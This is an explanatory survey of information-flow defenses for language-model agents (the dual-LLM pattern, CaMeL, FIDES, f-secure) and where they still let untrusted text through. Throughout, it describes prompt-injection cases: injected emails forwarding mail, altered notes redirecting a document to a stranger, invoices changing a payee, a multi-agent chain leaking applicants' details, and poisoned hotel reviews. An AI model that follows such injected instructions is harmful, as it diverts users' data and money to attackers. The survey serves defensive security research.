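# Where information-flow defenses for language-model agents let untrusted data through

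## What noninterference would require of an agent that reads untrusted text

Information-flow control refers to computer-security techniques that track where data came from and limit what it may affect. Researchers developed it from the 1970s onward for operating systems and programming languages, and have since applied it to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model carries out a user's task by calling software tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a web browser. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them. The dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES keep such text away from an agent's decisions or admit it only under restrictions.

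Noninterference is the strictest standard in this field. A system meets it for a given class of untrusted or secret inputs when changing those inputs does not change the protected outputs. An agent that met it would be very hard to hijack but of limited use, because people want agents to act on what they read. All three designs therefore contain relaxations, which are points where they permit a flow that strict noninterference forbids.

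### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced FIDES, describes how a typical agent works. The application sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of each tool and its parameters. The model outputs either text for the user or a tool call with particular arguments. If it outputs a tool call, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tools to call and in what order. In the simplest agents, it is the language model plus a little code that passes along its tool calls.

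An agent receives tool results and user instructions in one stream of text. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails, from an outsider, contains an instruction to forward another message in the mailbox to the outsider's address. If the model treats that instruction as a command, it calls the mail tool and the message leaves the company. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker writes something the agent later reads, rather than addressing the agent directly.

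The attacker in this setting can feed text to the agent through some tools and watch the effects of others. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitored command shell for agents, gives an example of each. A shopping site may return reviews that the attacker wrote, and when the agent sends a request to a web server that the attacker runs, the attacker learns the requested address. The attacker does not control the user's request, the model or the agent's configuration.

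Information-flow control classifies text by its source and ignores its wording. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that persistent attackers have consistently evaded defenses that try to recognize malicious text by its wording.

### Integrity labels and confidentiality labels

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, according to whether an attacker could have written or altered it. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. The two labels vary independently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a company database returns trusted, confidential data, while a search of the public web returns untrusted, public data.

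When a program combines data, the result takes a label at least as restrictive as each input's, for both trust and confidentiality. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. Only readers allowed to see every input may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, the lowest label at or above both. Combined data takes that label.

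A monitor can track each variable in an ordinary program separately, but a language model processes the whole conversation at once, and nobody can reliably tell which sentences shaped its reply. To be safe, the monitor must give each reply the context label, which combines the labels of everything the model has read so far. Once an outsider's email enters the context, this label becomes untrusted, and so does every later tool request from the model, even one the user spelled out at the start.

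In their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) call this one-way movement label creep and judge that it made run-time labeling too restrictive for general use. Agents have the same problem: *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that the context label can quickly become too restrictive. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of agents and found that structural features of the network correlate strongly with the loss of usefulness (rank correlation up to 0.96). Better network layouts reduce the loss, but Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to lower labels.

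### Noninterference as a comparison of two runs

The formal definition comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They model a computer as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users, G, does not interfere with another group, H, if nothing that G does has any effect on what H can see. To state this exactly, take any sequence of commands w, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from G struck out. Noninterference requires, for every w and every user u in H,

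output(w, u) = output(purge(w), u).

In their standard military example, users with a high clearance must not interfere with users at a lower level, since any visible effect could carry a secret downward. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) explains the equation as an experiment in which the protected user issues one last command and studies the result for any sign that the forbidden commands took place. The system is secure if no such experiment can succeed.

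Later work mostly puts the same idea as a comparison of two runs that differ only in the forbidden input, and in this form it carries over to agents. For integrity, hold the user's task and all trusted data fixed and run the agent twice with different untrusted text, x and x′. The agent must make the same protected tool calls both times:

calls(x) = calls(x′).

For confidentiality, hold fixed everything except the secret data, s in one run and s′ in the other. Whatever an outsider can observe must be the same:

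observed(s) = observed(s′).

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on identical inputs may differ, and a definition of noninterference has to compare the probabilities of outcomes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, define it this way and prove that every agent written in their small programming language satisfies the definition, as long as the agent does not use the language's construct for relabeling data. Their definition ignores what an observer might learn from whether a run finishes, as nearly all such guarantees do.

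The integrity version of noninterference concerns what untrusted data can change, and the confidentiality version concerns what outsiders can learn. An injected instruction that deletes a calendar entry may reveal nothing to anyone, so a rule about who can read data will not stop it. Costa and colleagues note that their confidentiality check does not prevent prompt injection on its own, though it limits the damage by blocking disallowed disclosures. A model can also leak a secret with no attacker and no untrusted data in its context, for example by misreading a request and mailing a confidential file to the wrong person. A trusted label does not guarantee that data is correct either, because, as Sabelfeld and Myers observe, a system can damage integrity simply by computing incorrectly.

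Useful agents violate both versions by design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. This violates confidentiality noninterference because an outsider who writes in learns something about the user's calendar, even though the user set up the assistant to share that information. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that violates integrity noninterference because it pays the amount stated on an invoice that an attacker may have written.

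### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can influence a result in two ways. Let *a* be the restricted value and *b* a value that should not depend on it:

```
b = a
if a is even then b = 0 else b = 1
```

The first line is an explicit flow, in which the program copies restricted data into a result or computes the result directly from it. The second is an implicit flow. The value of *a* determines which assignment runs, so *b* ends up holding the last binary digit of *a* even though the line never copies *a*. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* uses a nearly identical pair, taken from Dorothy Denning's early work.

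Implicit flows are harder to catch because a skipped step can reveal as much as an executed one. Sabelfeld and Myers consider a program that sets a public variable to 1 only when a secret equals 1. When the secret has any other value, the program makes no assignment, so a monitor that checks assignments detects nothing. An observer who sees the variable unchanged still learns that the secret is not 1.

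Agents have both explicit and implicit flows. When an agent pastes the text of an email into a chat message, the flow is explicit. When it sends a message because an email contained a certain request, the flow is implicit, even if the message is a fixed phrase. Attacks divide along similar lines. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, separates attacks that alter which tools run from attacks that pass a bad value to a tool the user intended to run. The second type can work without a hidden instruction, for example through a false account number on an invoice.

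### Endorsement, declassification and downgraders

Designers of information-flow systems have long allowed exceptions, with different names depending on which label is affected. Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes as permitting less trusted data to influence protected decisions. Declassification releases confidential data to readers whom its label excluded. Garby and colleagues build endorsement into their language as a visible command and prove that relabeling data as trusted leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

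A downgrader is a component that may endorse or declassify information, and is therefore exempt from the flow rule that applies to the rest of the system. The term comes from military computing. Rushby's diagram of the American classification levels shows information moving freely upward from Unclassified to Top Secret, but downward only through a box marked Downgrader. The flow rule is enough to prevent leaks outside that box, but security for information passing through it depends on the downgrader releasing only what it should, which is why older systems classed such components as trusted.

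A design can also relax noninterference without a downgrader by not tracking some kind of flow. No component then decides to let that flow through. For instance, full taint tracking in FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying of secrets but not what an observer could infer from the order of tool calls. They deliberately chose this weaker property because, they write, enforcing noninterference would come close to banning every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read a secret.

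In a conventional program, a developer can write each endorsement or declassification into the code once and have someone review it. Dongol notes that an agent would need different endorsements for each task because its behavior changes with the task. He instead drops the fixed rule and compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An injected second payment fails this test because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice, but an injected change of payee passes because an invoice naming the attacker as payee would have had the same result. The test therefore allows some outcomes that a user would call theft, and it assumes that the agent fixed its plan before reading any untrusted text.

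### The meeting request

A small test case from Costa and colleagues shows where noninterference conflicts with ordinary usefulness. The user asks the agent to read the top three emails in the mailbox and create a calendar event if any contains a meeting request. A simple agent first calls the email-reading tool. If it finds a request for a meeting with Alice and Charlie on Friday at 3 p.m., it calls the calendar tool with those details; otherwise, it stops.

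Suppose the agent runs twice, with mailboxes that are identical except for one message from an outsider, which proposes a meeting in the first run and is a newsletter in the second. The agent should create an event in the first run and none in the second. Integrity noninterference requires the same calendar calls in both, since only untrusted text has changed, so an agent that obeys it must get at least one of the runs wrong. This happens because the user asked for an action that depends on what an outsider wrote, even though there was no attacker and the model made no mistake. The task contains an implicit flow, because the email determines whether the calendar tool runs, and an explicit one, because the date and the names come from the email.

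Costa and colleagues distinguish data-independent tasks from data-dependent ones. A task is data-independent if a single sequence of actions, ending in an answer to the user, completes it correctly in every situation the agent might face, which here means every possible mailbox. A planner could write that sequence down before reading anything. If no single sequence works for every mailbox, as with the meeting request, the task is data-dependent. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent, provided the planner can refer to the emails by a placeholder. Forwarding a summary of them is also data-independent if a separate model without tools writes the summary.

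An agent's actions can depend on data without any loss of integrity if that data is trusted. For example, an agent working through a to-do list that only its user can edit has to read the list before acting, but no outsider influences the result. Whenever untrusted data determines which protected action the agent takes, however, the argument from the two mailboxes applies, so a design must either refuse the task or relax the rule. Asking the user to confirm the event also relaxes the rule, with the user as the downgrader.

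Data-independent tasks only partly avoid the dilemma. Their sequence of tool calls can stay fixed whatever the emails contain, but the forwarded message still consists of untrusted text, so a rule that protected the contents of messages as well as the choice of tools would forbid it. This wider rule also reduces how many tasks an agent can complete. When Girrens and Wang checked complete plans against strict integrity and confidentiality rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because plans passed untrusted tool results to actions that required trusted input.

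The harder problem arises more often in some kinds of work than in others. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand and classed 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack chat tasks. In the meeting example, the planner needs only one bit from the untrusted text to choose its next step, namely whether any of the emails contains a request.

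## How the dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES keep planning apart from untrusted text

In a simple agent loop, the planner has to read the emails in full to get that one bit. The dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES reduce this exposure to untrusted text. Each gives the text to a quarantined model, which is a language model without tools, while the planner refers to the text by a variable name. Ordinary software stores the text, passes it to whichever component needs it and runs the tools.

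Designs of this kind assume that no language model will ignore injected instructions every time. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defenses rely on the current class of language models. They say better models and better attack detection may improve security, but only as heuristics. They point to computer vision, where adversarial examples remain an open problem after more than a decade of research. This judgment rests on experience, not proof, and it concerns agents meant to carry out any task with powerful tools.

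Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore propose giving up some tasks. Their guiding rule is that untrusted text an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In one pattern that follows this rule, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data. For example, an agent asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a fixed address. Malicious text in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but cannot add a call or redirect the message. The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL extend this idea to tasks where a language model must process the data along the way.

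### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant into two language models and a controller. The privileged model, the planner, takes the user's request and chooses the tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker might have written, and Willison expects it to "go rogue at any moment". The controller is regular software that talks to the user, starts both models, runs the tools and stores untrusted text in variables.

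When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together as follows:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and assigns the result to a variable, `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
5. The controller inserts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the reply as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
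6. The privileged model writes an answer containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary on the user's screen.

The privileged model receives the request, the variable names and a notice that a step has finished, but never the email or the summary. The summary must be isolated like the email because an injected instruction can make the quarantined model copy that instruction into its reply. Willison lets the privileged model read a reply only when ordinary code can verify it, as with a choice from a fixed set of categories.

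The quarantined model can be the same model as the planner, as long as the two have separate conversations. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used one model for both roles in every benchmark test. In the language that Garby and colleagues designed, a program can quarantine a prompt by copying the current conversation, clearing the copy's history, running the prompt there and discarding the copy. Variable names can stand in for file contents as well as tool results. Kim and colleagues' system, DualView, keeps a second copy of the agent's files in which variables replace the untrusted data.

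Willison calls his dual-LLM pattern "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

The pattern also has a gap that remains even when it is programmed correctly. Willison's later post, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), describes an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The planner has the quarantined model extract the address from the notes. Someone who can tamper with the notes can make that model return a different address. The planner sees only a variable name, so it makes the tool calls the user wanted, in the right order, but sends the document to the wrong address.

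### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. It keeps the separation between the two models and adds a record of where each value came from.

CaMeL's planner writes a complete program before any tool runs. Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

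```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

The planner writes this program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, without seeing the email or the address. If a program fails and needs another attempt, the planner also receives error messages, which CaMeL censors to limit the information they could carry, according to Garby and colleagues.

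Planning in advance is harder than planning step by step. An ordinary agent can call a tool and then find the part of the result it needs. CaMeL's planner has to write the code that extracts that part before the result exists, so it needs the format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not specify these formats. Peters-Gill and colleagues added them for their tests, as CaMeL's developers had for theirs, and consider this a small task that a developer does once for each set of tools.

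A custom interpreter runs the program, which must be written in a restricted version of Python. It parses the program into a tree and evaluates the tree one node at a time. The interpreter calls the tools and the quarantined model and stores what they return. Since every value passes through it, it can record which earlier values each new one depends on. In the example, `address` depends on `email`, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted even though the program came from a trusted request. The program also requires the quarantined model to return text in the form of an email address. An attacker who wrote the email could choose the address, but could not make the model return a paragraph of instructions instead.

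CaMeL attaches tags called capabilities to values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that these tags record a value's sources and who may read it, so they serve as integrity and confidentiality labels. Girrens and Wang contrast them with labels drawn only from a lattice. A two-level integrity label reduces a value's origin to trusted or untrusted, whereas CaMeL keeps the origin itself, so each tool's policy can decide which origins to accept.

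Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy check, an ordinary Python function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. In Willison's example, the agent may always fetch the last email, but may send a message without asking only if the recipient is trusted. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user to approve it. This check closes the gap in the dual-LLM pattern if someone has written a suitable policy for the mail tool. CaMeL's developers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to specify and maintain these policies, and that repeated requests for approval can tire them.

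Each check covers only the call about to run. Nikolaou and colleagues observe that CaMeL has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, such as one requiring an agent that handles security alerts to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Having the plan as a written program makes such a rule easier to check, because software can examine the program before it runs. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a finite set of states and transitions, and a model checker searches the possible paths for one that breaks the rule. If the checker finds one, it returns a description of that path to the planner, which revises the program. This happens before any tool has returned data, so the revision cannot expose the planner to untrusted text.

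Separating the models can also protect privacy. Because the planner never receives tool results, a company that hosts it does not see the user's emails. CaMeL's developers suggest pairing a powerful hosted planner with a smaller quarantined model on the user's machine, since extracting an address is probably easier than writing a plan.

### FIDES

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses one step at a time. It labels every message in the conversation for integrity and confidentiality. The user's request and the system instructions normally start out trusted and public. Tools label the data they return, either as a whole or field by field. In the tests, code wrapped around each tool added these labels, for example by inferring who may read an email from its sender and recipients.

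FIDES hides some data from the planner to keep tool results from raising the context label. Before the planner sees a result, ordinary code compares the label of each part with the current context label. If the part's label is at or below the context label in the lattice, the code shows the part to the planner. Otherwise, it stores the part in a new variable and shows only the variable's name. The context label doesn't change, because combining it with any label at or below it gives the same context label.

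In Willison's example, the controller hides the whole email, whereas FIDES might show the planner an authenticated sender's address and hide only the body. In one of the banking tests, the planner acted on visible fields alone. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, while variables hid the subject lines. It judged one large payment suspicious and changed the password without inspecting any subject lines. Costa and colleagues had expected the policy to block this task, but the planner broke no rule because it had used only trusted data. They attribute the outcome to an incorrect decision by the model. Respecting the labels did not guarantee that it had enough information to decide well.

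The planner can use hidden data through two special tools:

- `query_llm` sends a question and chosen variables to a quarantined model. The planner can specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no, and constrained decoding then prevents the model from generating anything that does not fit. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label combines those of the context and of every variable the model read.
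- `inspect` places the contents of a variable in the planner's conversation. The context label rises to cover those contents, so policy checks may block later tool calls.

A FIDES planner can use `inspect` to read raw untrusted text, whereas the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL forbid the planner from reading it. When the planner does not need to know what the text contains, it can use `query_llm` alone. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize the top three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack. The planner requests the emails and receives the name `#read_emails_0`. It passes that name to `query_llm` with an instruction to summarize, and receives the name `#query_llm_0`. It then calls the Slack tool with the recipient from the user's request and `#query_llm_0` as the message. Ordinary code replaces the name with the summary just before the tool runs.

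At that point, the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted, while the message is untrusted. FIDES labels each separately, so a policy can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted message. A malicious email could still instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could prevent this by requiring trusted arguments as well, but it would also block honest summaries of outsiders' emails.

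The policy check takes place immediately before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules and use variants and combinations of them in their tests:

- **Consequential actions:** the agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If *R* is the set of people in a group chat and *S* is the set allowed to read the message, every member of *R* must belong to *S*.

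Even without the confidentiality rule, the rule on consequential actions prevents untrusted text from causing a disclosure. The agent may send confidential data to someone who isn't permitted to read it, but only when the choice of tool and the arguments are trusted. Costa and colleagues assume that such a disclosure is intentional, but that assumption fails if the model misreads the request.

The planner in FIDES can open a variable and follow instructions it finds there, so hiding data in variables would not be enough to protect the agent. In the AgentDojo tests, 21 injections succeeded with the policy checks turned off and none with them on. The planner in CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern has no tool for opening variables, so the separation itself keeps injected instructions from rewriting the plan.

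### What each design guarantees

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) makes the strongest formal claim, about an earlier design called f-secure. The design divides the agent into a planner, an executor that follows fixed rules and a security monitor. The planner is a language model that writes one structured step at a time. The executor runs each step, starting another language model if the step involves untrusted text. Before the planner uses an earlier result, the monitor checks the integrity label of each item in it and lets through only trusted items.

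In one example, the user asks the agent to email a manager if any company budget exceeds $1,000. A search of the mailbox returns messages from two coworkers, whom the user trusts, and one from an attacker. The monitor withholds the attacker's message, and the planner reads the coworkers' figures, $724 and $1,024, and decides to notify the manager. The agent completes a task that depends on the contents of the emails without letting an outsider affect its plan. However, it could not act on a genuine budget from an outside supplier unless the user had marked the supplier as trusted.

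Wu and colleagues call the property they prove execution trace non-compromise. Let *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ be two collections of information that agree on everything trusted but may differ elsewhere. For every user query *q* and every sequence of steps π,

Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₁] = Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₂].

This is probabilistic integrity noninterference for the agent's plan. It does not protect the data the steps produce. For example, a web page could still make the executor's language model refuse to summarize the page, a case that Wu and colleagues place outside their scope.

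Costa and colleagues object that, despite the proof, the practical implementation of f-secure lets insecure implicit flows affect plans. They do not say which flows they mean, but one is probably the retry mechanism that Wu and colleagues describe. If a step fails, the monitor requests a new one from the planner, and only successful steps enter the recorded plan. Suppose that the planner is equally likely to propose step A or step B, and that A fails when a file contains certain untrusted text. Half of the recorded plans begin with A when the text is absent, but all of them begin with B when it is present, even though the planner never read the file. The equation can therefore hold only if untrusted data does not affect whether a step succeeds. Wu and colleagues concede that strict enforcement is impractical for a whole real system, and that a useful system will allow endorsement and declassification.

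Costa and colleagues claim explicit secrecy for FIDES rather than noninterference, so Garby and colleagues overstate the claim when they credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop. The formal treatment of FIDES assumes that the language model always gives the same output for the same input, and it omits side channels such as timing. Explicit secrecy concerns only confidentiality. Protection against injected actions comes from the policy checks, so it depends on correct labels and suitable policies.

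CaMeL has no comparable soundness theorem, according to Garby and colleagues. It also has no formal definition of how its programs run, so its Python code is in effect the only full statement of its flow rules. Garby and colleagues consider that code difficult to audit. CaMeL's developers call formalization a "crucial direction" for further work.

Peters-Gill and colleagues define a narrower property, control-flow integrity, and argue from CaMeL's design that a single CaMeL agent has it. An agent with this property must follow a program that is determined only by trusted information and specifies which tools will run for each possible set of results. Untrusted data may select one of the program's branches but may not add one. For the meeting request, the program could include a branch that creates an event if the quarantined model reports a request. A mailbox with a request and one without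 could then lead to different tool calls, which violates noninterference, but control-flow integrity holds because the planner wrote both branches before the agent read any email.

Control-flow integrity can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents without tool policies and asked them to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, another sent messages and the third coordinated them. The coordinator put a summary of the database contents into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as a trusted instruction from its user. Although each agent followed its own program, an instruction hidden in the database reached the messaging agent's planner, and that agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

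To protect control flow when agents call one another, multi-CaMeL gives each request one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the receiving agent's planner sees only the names of the data values. The multi-CaMeL paper proves that without such a separation, control-flow integrity fails in every hierarchy of two or more agents that has a tool returning untrusted data, assuming users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another.

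Willison argues for the dual-LLM pattern informally, without a definition of security or a theorem. His argument relies on the controller never passing unverified text to the planner.

| Design | What is isolated | Stated guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern (2023) | The planner, from all untrusted text except verified fixed categories | None formally; an informal argument that injected text cannot choose tools |
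| f-secure (2024) | The planner, from every item labeled untrusted | A theorem that untrusted data does not change the probability of any plan; Costa and colleagues dispute that the implementation achieves this |
| CaMeL (2025) | The planner, from tool results; policies restrict where values may go | No soundness theorem; control-flow integrity for a single agent, argued from the design |
| FIDES (2025) | The planner, from data that would raise the context label, unless it inspects that data | Explicit secrecy, for confidentiality only; policy checks before tool calls |

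## Untrusted values in tool arguments and in answers to the user

Isolating the planner protects the choice of tools, but in many useful tasks some of a tool call's arguments come from text that an outsider could have written. Integrity noninterference does not let untrusted text change any argument that counts as part of the protected call. The dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES can all run calls with such arguments, which makes this the most common relaxation among them. Including a summary of untrusted text in the agent's final answer is the same relaxation.

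### The document for Bob

Willison reproduces the CaMeL paper's diagram of the plan for sending Bob his document. The agent finds the meeting notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. The user's request determines these steps, but the name and address come from the notes.

An attacker who can edit the notes can change the file name to send Bob the wrong file, change the address to send the right file to a stranger, or change both to receive any file the agent can fetch. Even when both are changed, the plan looks exactly like the one the user wanted. The dual-LLM pattern doesn't prevent any of these attacks because it has no policy check on the two values. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) treats this kind of data manipulation as a general limit of the pattern.

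CaMeL's check on the recipient can refuse an address taken from the notes, unless the address is already trusted under the user's policies or the user approves it. Girrens and Wang point out that a second rule can restrict the document to its authorized readers. Together, the two rules keep a private document from reaching a stranger unless the user approves it.

An attacker who alters the notes could still send the file to the wrong colleague if the policy accepts every known address. If Bob may read several files, the attacker could also choose which one he gets. The user's request does not specify the recipient or the file, since it refers to the notes for both.

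Some designs accept an untrusted recipient and protect the message instead. In a CaMeL-style example from Garby and colleagues, the user asks an agent to send a meeting reminder to the sender of an email. When they ran a simple agent on this task, an injected instruction turned the reminder into a cancellation. In their safer version, the planner writes the subject and body before any model reads the email, and the mail tool sends the message only if both are trusted. Their noninterference theorem implies that nothing in the email can change the subject or body of a message that passes this check.

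The theorem gives no such protection for the recipient's address, which the quarantined model extracts from the email. An attacker could redirect the reminder and learn that the meeting exists. The reminder reveals little else because its text is fixed, but under the same policy an attacker could redirect Bob's document and get the whole file. Garby and colleagues mention a variant for such cases that allows messages with secret bodies to go only to recipients on an approved list.

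### Which arguments must be trusted

FIDES can enforce the opposite rule. In the earlier example of a summary sent on Slack, Costa and colleagues require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted, but let the message depend on untrusted content.

A message to a trusted recipient can still leak sensitive data. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Every call matches the request, yet the teammate receives sensitive data. A defense therefore needs a confidentiality rule as well as the integrity rule.

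*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) generalizes the distinction between recipient and message. It calls an argument authority-bearing if changing it can change who receives something, which resource a tool uses or whose authority the tool acts under. It classifies recipients, file paths and meeting participants as authority-bearing, and subjects, message bodies and file contents as content.

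The checker applies strict rules to authority-bearing arguments and looser ones to content. In a test with 200 synthetic attacks, none of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded, and separate syntax checks stopped another 34 on database queries. Of the 32 attacks on content and similar fields, 24 succeeded, including every attempt to alter an email subject, an event description or the contents of a file. An attacker could therefore put phishing text in a message sent to the person the user chose.

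The test favored the checker because Ameur and colleagues gave it the user's intent and identified which documents contained injections and which arguments were authority-bearing. When it had to infer the role of 150 arguments from six outside connectors, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. Missed arguments skip the strict check.

Ameur and colleagues also show that a trusted source can supply the wrong value. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager" and the planner picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted, so a check on the source alone accepts the address. Such a check let through 50 out of 50 attacks of this type.

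Ameur and colleagues modeled a check on CaMeL that required each value to appear word for word in the request. It blocked all 50 attacks but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because the user had referred to a person or a server by an alias. Their own checker, which looks up aliases in hand-written tables, blocked every attack and completed every legitimate task. Such a table could supply Bob's address, but the document's name would still have to come from the notes.

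### Policy P1* and the Slack channel

For most tools in their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy, P1*, than the one in their message example. P1* checks the label of the tool call itself, which reflects the context in which the planner chose the tool, but not the labels of the arguments. They applied only P1* to 21 of the 27 tools they list, including those that send money, share files, book hotels and change passwords.

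Their published trace of a Slack task shows what this permits. The user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner is a simpler variant of FIDES, with neither a quarantined model nor a way to open variables:

1. The planner requests the list of channels. Channel names count as untrusted in this environment, so it receives a variable for each one.
2. It passes these variables to the tool that reads messages. Each result is a list in which variables replace the sender, recipient and body of every message, so the planner can count the messages without reading them.
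3. One list is empty. The planner calls the tool that adds a user to a channel, with "Alice" as the user and `#get_channels-result-0-3#` as the channel.

The choice of tool and the name Alice are trusted, but the channel name is not. The basic rule for consequential actions requires trusted arguments, so it would block this ordinary request, but P1* allows it.

No model reads the messages, so an instruction hidden in one cannot change which channel Alice is added to. Anyone who posts a message can still affect the choice by changing a count, and anyone able to create an empty channel could get Alice added to it. The user accepted some of this influence by asking for a choice based on message counts. The channel is still an authority-bearing argument in Ameur and colleagues' sense, because it determines which resource the tool changes.

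P1* is riskier when untrusted text supplies a payee. Suppose the planner decides to pay an invoice and has the quarantined model extract the account number. The planner never opens the variable holding that number, so its context stays trusted and P1* allows payment to whatever account the invoice lists. P1* would also allow the attack on Bob's address. In the tests, the policy for sending email also accepted any call that satisfied P1*. FIDES could enforce the stricter rule on recipients, but the tested policies did not use it.

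No injection against FIDES succeeded with the policy checks on, but the test attack planted instructions to carry out a sequence of tool calls. The result is weaker evidence of security against an attacker who keeps the same sequence of calls and changes one value.

The published rules differ widely in what they protect:

| Rule | What must be trusted | What untrusted text may still supply |
|---|---|---|
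| FIDES, basic rule for consequential actions | The choice of tool and all arguments | No part of the call |
| FIDES, message example | The choice of tool and the recipient | The message |
| FIDES, P1* | The choice of tool | Any argument |
| CaMeL, mail rule described by Willison | The recipient | The subject and body |
| Garby and colleagues, mail example | The subject and body | The recipient |
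| Garby and colleagues, immediate bank transfer | The recipient | The amount, subject and date |

Writing such rules takes judgment about each tool, and similar tools can end up with different protection. In Garby and colleagues' banking agent, an immediate transfer requires a trusted recipient, but the listed rule for scheduling a new payment requires only a trusted amount. They describe their policies as deliberately simpler than CaMeL's.

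For some requests, no choice of which arguments to protect works well. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. An attacker who replaces the file's contents controls the payment, even though the agent does what the user asked. Garby and colleagues observe that information-flow control can block this attack only by keeping all untrusted file contents away from the payment tool, which also blocks legitimate bills. They report that CaMeL's developers exclude such payments from their threat model. Garby and colleagues' own agent made the attacker's payment in two test runs because its plan had endorsed the file's contents in advance.

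### Text that the user reads

FIDES applies its policies just before tool calls, so it doesn't check the agent's final answer. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential for this purpose, though they note that an application could check replies as well. An attacker who writes a hotel review can therefore distort a summary of the reviews or add a recommendation to it. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks is designed to make the assistant praise a chosen destination.

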